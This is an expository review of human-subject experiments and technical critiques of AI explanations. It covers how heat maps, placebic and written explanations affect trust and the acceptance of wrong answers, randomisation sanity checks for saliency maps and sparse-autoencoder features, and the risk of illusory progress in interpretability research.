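If one group sees a heat map and the other gets no explanation, the experiment measures the combined effect of the picture and the information in it. To isolate the picture's effect, experimenters have to give the second group the same information without the picture. They also have to compare right and wrong explanations that look alike if they want to isolate the effect of correctness.

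### Explanations with no content

People are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. An app could show an equally empty justification, such as that it recommends a meal because its algorithm selected that meal. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested whether empty explanations also increase trust in software.

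In one laboratory study, 30 people tried a prototype of a nutrition app. One group got no explanation of the app's recommendations, another got a real explanation, and the third got a "placebic" explanation, which had no content. The placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. This design separates the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content, but about ten people per group are far too few to show that the two kinds work equally well. The 95% confidence interval for a standardised difference between two groups would extend about 0.9 in each direction.

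*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports mixed results from later experiments. In one, placebic explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did. In another, placebic explanations raised trust when people thought they came from a human, but not from a machine. In a study of chess puzzles, people did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones.

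An explanation can also make people less willing to follow an AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Some participants saw an AI's prediction with a "bogus" explanation, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who saw no explanation. People tended to go with their own intuition, so perhaps the explanation mostly gave them something to disagree with.

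### Heat maps beside a prediction

One experiment with saliency maps closely resembles the later work on brain images in both design and result. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to guess a person's age from a photograph with the help of a neural network. Some participants also saw a saliency map, which came from an accurate model, an inaccurate one, or a random process that ignored the photograph.

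The network's predictions made people's guesses more accurate. None of the maps, including the random ones, significantly changed people's accuracy or their trust in the network, so the experiment found no clear effect of either a map's presence or its correctness. People seem to have mostly ignored the maps, perhaps because they could judge the age of the face for themselves. A map might matter more to someone who has no other way to check the answer.

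The results of *HIVE* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) were less reassuring. The study tested four kinds of visual explanation for image classifiers with nearly 1,000 people. It found that the explanations led people to trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and that people could not use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. To know how much of that trust came from the explanations, we would need to know how much people trusted the same predictions without them.

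*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how Kim and colleagues tested two of the four methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which explain a prediction by matching parts of an image to learned examples, called prototypes. Participants rated the matches on fine-grained scales, which is unreliable for vague concepts, and were not shown how strongly each prototype had activated. They might have been better at catching errors if they had seen the whole explanation.

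*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were about 97%, 76% and 3% accurate, each shown with faithful explanations, random explanations or none. Explanations did not raise people's reported trust in any of the classifiers, and they lowered it for the most accurate one. Even its faithful explanations may have looked odd, because the classifier relied on statistical patterns rather than the reasons a person would give. People did not trust the least accurate classifier, whichever explanations they saw.

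Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found something similar with an image classifier. People underestimated how often it was right when its explanations made little sense to them. So people do respond to the content of an explanation when they can see that it is poor. But they were judging whether the explanation made sense to a human, not whether it described the model correctly. Judging explanations this way would lead them to trust a model too much if its explanations were sensible but false.

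### Written explanations and wrong answers

The evidence that explanations make people accept wrong answers is stronger for text. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with more than 1,500 people. Those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from about 6,400 decisions. People followed an AI's predictions more often when they also saw a neutral written explanation, but they were no more accurate. Making the text extremely persuasive did not increase reliance further. Both experiments compare having an explanation with having none, so the measured effect includes the effect of any useful information in the explanation.

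Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of text on problems that participants were unlikely to be able to solve. They recruited high school graduates and showed them eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Each participant saw the answers in one of five ways:

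- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering
- the answer with a summary of that trace
- the answer with an argument that it was correct
- the answer with arguments for and against it

Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Palod and colleagues concluded that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their own figures give a different impression. Half the answers were correct, so one can work out the share of wrong answers that people accepted from their overall accuracy and the share of correct answers they accepted. For the reasoning trace, it is

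$$1 - (2 \times 0.604 - 0.760) \approx 0.55$$

The same calculation gives the last column of this table:

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The trace made people accept 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and 2 points more of the wrong ones, which is roughly what a useful explanation should do. The one-sided argument looks worse, but it raised acceptance of correct answers more than the trace did. When people saw the answer alone, 47% of the answers they accepted were wrong, the highest proportion in any group. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

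Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them. A difference of up to about 14 percentage points in how often people accepted wrong answers could therefore easily be chance, and none of the explanations made that large a difference. The experiment doesn't show that arguments on both sides protect people from accepting wrong answers, but it would be reasonable to test this with a larger group.

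An explanation can also help people find an AI's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of them correctly. Students who read its explanations as well as its answers accepted 89% of its correct answers, compared with 63% for students who saw only the answers. When the AI was wrong, students who read the explanations found the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 28% for those who didn't. Overall, the students who read explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, more than the AI's 60%.

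This is one of the clearest benefits of an explanation in these experiments, and it probably depends on the task. A reader can check each step of a written argument about a logic question against the question's text. Most people find it much harder to check an explanation of what happens inside a neural network. Even with the explanations, the students missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

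Judging explanations one at a time may make the problem worse, because readers with nothing to compare an explanation to have little chance of noticing its flaws. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma in which people who saw answers in isolation found those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

### Pictures compared with text

Cohen and colleagues also compared heat maps with text directly, using visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The heat maps showed how much the AI's score for its answer changed when software covered each part of the image.

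In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times, first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing either a heat map or a written explanation. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

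Students became more accurate but no more confident after seeing the AI's answer, and then seeing the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. The added confidence looks unwarranted, but some of it could have come from having another chance to think, because no students answered a third time without an explanation. The averages also combine heat maps with text, so they can't show the effect of the heat maps alone.

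The next experiment tested the formats separately, randomly assigning 100 students to solve puzzles alone or with the AI's answer. Some of those who saw the answer also saw a heat map, a written explanation or the probability the AI gave to each option. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups with AI help. The heat map received the lowest average rating for felt understanding, 3.52 out of 5, compared with 4.10 for the text and 4.21 for the probabilities. These differences were not significant with 20 people per group, and the heat maps explained a different AI model from the written explanations. Still, the experiment found no sign that a colourful picture is especially good at making people feel they understand.

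Other comparisons of format have produced conflicting results. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, pictures and ordinary language as ways to explain an optimisation method that searches for good settings with few trials. All three raised trust above its starting level, but people also became more familiar with the system, so practice may account for some of the increase. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) concluded that the form and interactivity of explanations play a "decisive role" in trust, though it relied on self-reported trust and a moderate sample.

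*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations made them slower and less satisfied. In contrast, readers of psychological explanations rated longer ones more highly, perhaps because they did not have to use the explanations to do anything.

### When the heat map is wrong

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, isolated correctness better than most studies. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line's class was determined by one feature, either a peak or a valley, which was hard to spot among other peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map over the line showed where to look.

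One group saw the heat map in the right place. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature, without changing its general appearance. Each person practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's decision after each prediction. They then predicted its decisions for 20 new lines without feedback. Random guessing would get about half of these right.

| Overlap with the feature | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern | Agreed that they understood the AI |
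|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not listed |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

People with a 70% correct map predicted the AI's decisions only slightly better than chance, but 40% of them still agreed that they understood how it worked. Their advantage over guessing was about three quarters smaller than that of people with a fully correct map (4.4 percentage points rather than 19), while the share who felt they understood was only about a third smaller.

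People overestimated their understanding even when the map was fully correct. Of the 51 people who saw a correct map, 59% agreed that they understood the AI, but only 14 could name the pattern it used. The second figure understates what they had learned, since some people who predicted the AI's decisions very well could not put the rule into words. Even so, people's ratings of the explanations were only weakly to moderately related to their scores when the map was fully correct, and mostly unrelated when it was not.

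This experiment shows that a picture of an AI's reasoning can be wrong without a matching drop in readers' confidence. It doesn't show that the picture created the confidence, because everyone saw a heat map. Some people might have claimed to understand the AI after 20 rounds of practice without one.

According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who read understandable explanations felt they understood a model's behaviour but were bad at predicting its decisions in new cases. Chromik and colleagues had reported a similar gap in 2021. Irrelevant neuroscience seems to produce a comparable illusion of knowing a mechanism.

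### A picture of a language model's internals

The heat maps in these experiments show which parts of an input mattered to a model. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a picture based on activity inside a language model. They asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot that ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model.

To measure a trait such as empathy, the researchers gave the model instructions to be empathetic and instructions to be cold, and recorded its internal activity as it responded. The difference between the two average patterns of activity gave them a direction that stood for empathy. They could then score a participant's instructions by how far the model's activity while reading them pointed in that direction:

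$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

Here **a** is the activity at the end of the instructions and **b** is the direction for the trait. One group saw the scores in a "sunburst", a ring of coloured wedges that extend further for stronger traits. The other group saw only definitions of the traits. Both groups then chatted with their bots for ten minutes.

Afterwards, people who had seen the sunburst rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). They found the picture very helpful and wanted to use it again. But they were no more confident than the others that they could predict unintended behaviour, and they didn't make more changes to their instructions. The two groups' chatbots ended up with similar trait scores.

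Karny and colleagues concluded that the sunburst picture increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The group that saw it was already somewhat more trusting beforehand. That difference was not significant, but it was about 0.29 standard deviations, judging from the published test, compared with 0.46 afterwards. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how much each person's trust changed (p = 0.44).

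If trust did rise, it is hard to say whether it should have. A low toxicity score is a reason to trust a chatbot more, provided the score is accurate. To check the scores, the researchers had another AI model write instructions that called for different levels of each trait. For empathy, formality and some other traits, the scores closely followed the level requested. For hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, the requested level accounted for only 34% of the variation in scores. Misplaced trust could do real harm with this trait. One participant said that they had asked for honesty, saw in the picture that it "wasn't prioritized", and then received false information, so the warning seems to have been right in at least one case.

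The researchers also reported that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. However, the researchers compared participants' expectations with the scores rather than with what the chatbots did, so some of the errors could be in the scores.

The control group saw neither the picture nor the scores, so the experiment tests the combined effect of information about a model's internals and the way that information was presented. A group that read the same scores in a plain list would have shown how much the sunburst picture itself contributed.

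No published experiment appears to compare people's confidence in the same interpretability claim with and without a feature page (a display of the examples that most strongly activate a feature), an activation plot or a circuit graph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, recommends tests in which several people write their own descriptions of the examples that activate a feature. Researchers would then measure how well these descriptions agree with one another and with a machine-generated one. This would show whether readers see the same pattern. But they could agree on a pattern that has little to do with what the feature does, and the test would not measure whether the display had made them overconfident.

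### People who work with AI

The people who read circuit graphs are mostly AI researchers, so it matters whether training in AI protects them from being convinced by weak explanations. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants saw three kinds of explanation for an AI agent's actions: sentences that justified the action, sentences that did not, and bare Q-values, which are numbers that estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring.

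*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) reports, from an earlier version of the study, that both groups placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical thinking, even when they did not fully understand them, while people without one thought that an agent with incomprehensible numbers must be intelligent. This comparison concerns the format of an explanation and involves no pictures. It also does not fit well with the nonsense maths experiment, where people with technical degrees gave no clear credit for a meaningless equation. The Q-values were real and came from the AI group's own field, which may have made them easier for that group to trust without checking.

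Kaur and colleagues found further reason for doubt in 2020, when they studied how data scientists use interpretability tools. People typically did not use the tools as the designers had intended, according to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021). People can misuse a tool without being too confident in its output, but someone who misreads a plot can't know how strongly it supports a claim.

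Knowledge of the subject is a different kind of expertise. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy on average, but they did more harm to people who knew little about birds than to experts, who can check an explanation against the bird.

Experts may still trust a system more when its suggestions are explained. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average trust was 8.8 for an AI that explained its suggestions, 7.3 for one that did not, and 8.4 for their own unaided scoring. One specialist wrote that an explanation had "partially convinced" them to mark an awakening, but the trust ratings don't measure whether that was a good decision.

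*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared several types of explanation with none in two experiments on predictive policing. In the experiment where participants drew on professional judgement, a hybrid explanation made them feel more trust than the other types did, but did not make them better at trusting the system only when they should. The increase in felt trust did not appear in the other experiment.

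These experts knew about birds, sleep or policing, so they could compare the AI's output with what they already knew. An interpretability researcher often has no independent knowledge of what a feature inside a network represents, because the picture is the main way to find out.

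## Cases in which pictures of neural networks misled researchers

Researchers can check a picture of a network's internals, even without knowing what the network has learned, by drawing the same picture for an untrained network. If the two pictures look alike, the first probably doesn't show anything the trained network learned. Some popular saliency maps have failed this check, and so have automatic scores for features in language models.

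### Redrawing the map with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heat maps for image classifiers this way. One of their networks was Inception v3, which names the main object in a photograph. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the saliency map for a photograph, such as one of a junco (a small bird), using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights nearest the network's output with random numbers and draw the map again. (The weights are the connection strengths that the network learned in training.)
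3. Do the same for the next block of layers, and continue until every weight is random. For Inception v3, this takes 17 rounds.
4. Compare each new map with the original by eye and with measures of similarity, such as the correlation between their rankings of the pixels.

A network with random weights can't recognise a junco. If the original map showed how the trained network recognised one, the map should change a great deal as the network's weights are randomised.

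| Method | How it makes the map | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at a late layer to make a coarser map | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Map looked similar, but its signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies by the pixel values | Map looked similar, but its signs changed |
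| Guided Backprop | Works out the gradient but drops negative values on the way back through the network | Map hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backprop map | Map hardly changed |

The Guided Backprop maps stayed nearly the same in every network the researchers tried. Anyone using them to find out why a network made a mistake would have seen much the same map if the network had learned nothing. The method dates from 2014, and by 2018 another team had used it in a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound scans.

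Differences between integrated gradients maps are easy to miss by eye. These maps give positive values to pixels that count towards a category and negative values to those that count against it. Randomizing the network's weights scrambled the signs almost immediately, and the correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to zero. But many maps show only the size of each value, and in those the outline of the bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization.

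In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels they had shuffled. The network memorised the false labels but could only guess the labels of new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. The researchers compare this to a map of a CT scan that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, and so can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

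### Why the maps look like outlines

An edge detector is ordinary image software that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no neural network, yet its output looked strikingly similar to the Guided Backprop maps. To see why, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very simple network with one filter, a 3 × 3 grid of weights *w* that slides across the image. At each position, a unit switches on if the weighted sum of the pixels under the filter is positive, and the network adds up the units' outputs. The gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is then

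$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\;w_{kl}$$

where *a* is 1 if the unit at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a patch of plain sky, the units around every pixel are either all on or all off, so the gradient is the same across the patch. At the edge of a wing, some units are on and others are off, so the gradient differs from its surroundings. This can happen with random weights too, which is why an untrained network can draw outlines. Adebayo and colleagues could only suggest that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

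Another reason a map can resemble the image is that some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which copies the image into the map. When the researchers replaced the gradient with random numbers, the image's structure still dominated the map, especially if most of the image was blank. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication makes maps similar whatever the network's weights. They add that conclusions about image classifiers do not carry over directly to text.

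An outline of a bird is roughly what a viewer hopes to see. Leavitt and Morcos point out that edges stand out to people, so a map of edges will tend to match what a viewer thinks matters in the image, whether or not the network uses those edges.

### Arguments over the test

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the finding by testing eight methods that, like Guided Backprop, use modified rules to trace a decision back through the network. All of them except DeepLIFT produced maps that did not depend on the weights of the later layers. Those layers turn what the network has detected into a choice of category, so a map that does not depend on them can hardly explain why the network chose one category over another.

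Adebayo and two of his original co-authors repeated the test on a different network in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), with similar results. They also replaced a network's top layer with random weights and asked people to judge the network. Participants rejected it because its labels were wrong, but rarely because of its saliency maps.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that some methods might fail these checks because of the images used. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the correct map highlights the digit, and the map for a random network might too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly.

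Yona and Greenfeld therefore built images whose correct map they knew. Each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and they trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided Backprop passed the test because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. The evidence is mainly a handful of example maps that readers have to compare by eye, but it shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, which one wouldn't have guessed from the 2018 results.

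Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in how the test measures similarity. A common measure, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If the maps are identical, the factor equals 1. If a method ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time, the covariance would be about zero, and so would the factor. The noise would therefore get an excellent score, as if it were highly sensitive to the network's weights. Plain gradient maps are rather noisy, so this may partly explain why they did well.

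Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map shouldn't change much if randomising a layer doesn't change the network's behaviour much. This can happen in networks with skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 categories still resembled the original scores. But similar behaviour can't explain why the Guided Backprop maps changed little in 2018 even when every weight was random.

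Binder's team prefers a test that replaces the most highlighted parts of an image with a blurred copy and measures how far the network's score falls. Guided Backprop did better on this test than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that some of the team had developed and that had done badly on the randomisation test. The team had a stake in the dispute, but that doesn't affect their calculation about noise. They still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map.

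Passing that check is weak evidence that a map is correct. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that two existing methods pass after a simple change, which is to use the network's scores for all the categories and not just the one it chose. The change may have improved the maps, but researchers can also tune a method to pass a particular test. Failing is more informative, provided that the correct map for the trained network would differ from the map for a random one.

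### Readable features in random language models

Researchers who study language models often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in one layer of a model as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Each item is a candidate feature. Because there may be tens of thousands of them, researchers often use another language model to describe what the passages that activate a feature most strongly have in common. To score the description, they mark words in new passages and have a language model use the description to judge whether the marks show where the feature is active. A high score means that the description helps predict the feature's activity.

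*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one. The gap was wider for small models. In a control, the researchers gave a trained model new random noise in place of each word, even when a word repeated, and scores fell almost to chance.

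The control suggests that the readable features come from repeated words in the text. A random model can't write a sensible sentence, but it turns the same word into a similar pattern of activity each time, and an autoencoder can learn to pick out that pattern. One feature in a random model responded to the fragment "Stark" in passages about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. It was automatically described as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only that description might conclude that the model had a concept of authority. The example passages clearly show that the feature responds to a string of letters, so they were less misleading than the description.

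To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads across tokens, the words and fragments that a language model reads. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. Entropy tended to be lower in random models and did not rise in the same way. Some features of the trained model responded to many different tokens yet still matched their descriptions well, which suggests that these features captured a meaning the tokens share.

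The result is therefore less damaging to sparse autoencoders than it first appears. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the paper under an earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The later title attributes the problem to the scores instead. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may find more in trained models than in random ones, and they mention a study of chess games in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models. They claim that a high average score does not prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. Language models did the writing and scoring, so the experiment can't show whether people would have believed the descriptions.

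### Lessons from the salmon

A simple correction would have prevented the false result from the dead salmon that Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned in 2009. It divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests. For 50,000 voxels and the usual 5% threshold, a voxel would need a p-value below

$$\frac{0.05}{50{,}000} = 0.000001$$

With this threshold, an analysis of pure noise has at most a 5% chance of flagging any voxel at all.

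*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyzes a random version of the language model BERT. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activity and whether the reviews were positive. They tested many patterns of activity across its layers, and some correlations passed the 5% significance threshold. The researchers deliberately left out the standard correction for running many tests, which they expect would remove these weak correlations.

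The simple probe that predicted sentiment from the same random model is a harder case, because a correction for multiple tests wouldn't remove the result. Unlike the salmon's brain, a random network carries information about its input. A review that contains "dreadful" produces different activity from one that contains "superb", so a probe can predict sentiment even though the network has never learned to classify it.

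The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on random networks and measuring how much better the trained network does. When the researchers tried this with probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and other effects became much smaller. Researchers can also randomise just one part of the network, or compare the trained network with a version from partway through training. These comparisons are much easier than in neuroscience, where researchers can't reset part of a person's brain.

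A circuit graph can mislead even if it passes such a comparison. A network may have several routes that are each sufficient to produce the same answer, so different graphs can account for its behaviour equally well. The paper cites work in which researchers found many incompatible explanations for a single behaviour in small networks, including random ones. Someone who sees only one graph cannot tell how many others would have fitted.

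### Did the pictures slow the field?

Leavitt and Morcos argue that such failures amount to "illusory progress". They say researchers too often accepted what looked meaningful without stating a claim that an experiment could prove wrong. Besides saliency maps, their main example is the search for neurons that respond to one kind of thing, such as cats. If the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly all show cats, that suggests the network uses the neuron to recognise cats. Researchers can test this by switching the neuron off and checking whether the network still recognises cats.

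In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective neurons were no more important to a network's performance than neurons with no obvious meaning. Another team switched off a well-known "sentiment neuron" in a language model and found that the model could still detect sentiment almost as well. Switching off a neuron may have little effect because other neurons do the same job, so Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty for selective neurons. These networks generally performed about as well as usual, and sometimes better. But a study of language models found that switching off neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones.

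These experiments support the claim that intuition led some researchers to wrong conclusions, but they don't show that pictures slowed the field, because nobody knows what researchers would have discovered without the pictures. Some pictures may have suggested useful experiments, and Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an "indispensable first step". They advise researchers to be most sceptical when a picture feels most intuitive, and to predict what should happen if they change a particular part of the network.

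Some later work comes closer to this standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that researchers who intervene on a network's internals more often make claims that an experiment could refute, but rates these claims as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. To make them more falsifiable, researchers would need to know which part of the network they are changing, what the change should do and what result would count as failure.

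### A heat map that finds a real fault

Pictures can also correct a researcher's mistake. A neural network can give the right answers for the wrong reason if its training images contain a shortcut. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heat maps to expose such networks in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language. Investigators found that he was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

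For example, a network might recognise cows mainly by the grass around them. Its accuracy would look excellent as long as the test photographs also came from farms. A heat map that highlighted the grass would give a researcher reason to test the network on a picture of a cow on a beach. If the network failed, that would confirm the fault without relying on the map. The researcher would have expected the map to highlight the cow, so confirmation bias couldn't explain why the grass looked important.

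A saliency method can be useful for this purpose even if it does badly in the randomisation test. A map that doesn't depend on the later layers can't show why a network chose "cow" over "horse", but it may still show that the earlier layers respond strongly to the grass. Five of the six people on Lapuschkin's team also worked on Binder and colleagues' criticism of the test, so the case for heat maps here comes largely from one group.

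### Invalid pictures and persuaded readers

Most of these cases concern whether a picture or score is valid evidence about a network, not whether it persuades people more than it should. None of the studies compared people who saw a picture with people who read the same claim without it. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a genuine explanation, but they did not test how often this happens.

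Guided Backprop's attractive maps may well have helped it spread, which makes it the easiest of these cases to interpret as persuasion by pictures. Yona and Greenfeld note that the maps look more appealing than plain gradient maps, though there was no clear reason to think them more accurate. But researchers could also have adopted the method because others had published work with it or because the software was easy to get, and they might have trusted an equally misleading table of numbers for the same reasons.

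Critics also tend to examine methods they already suspect, so a collection of failures can't show how often pictures of neural networks mislead the people who use them. Successes like Lapuschkin's are a biased sample too, because researchers are more likely to publish a heat map that reveals a fault than one that reveals nothing.
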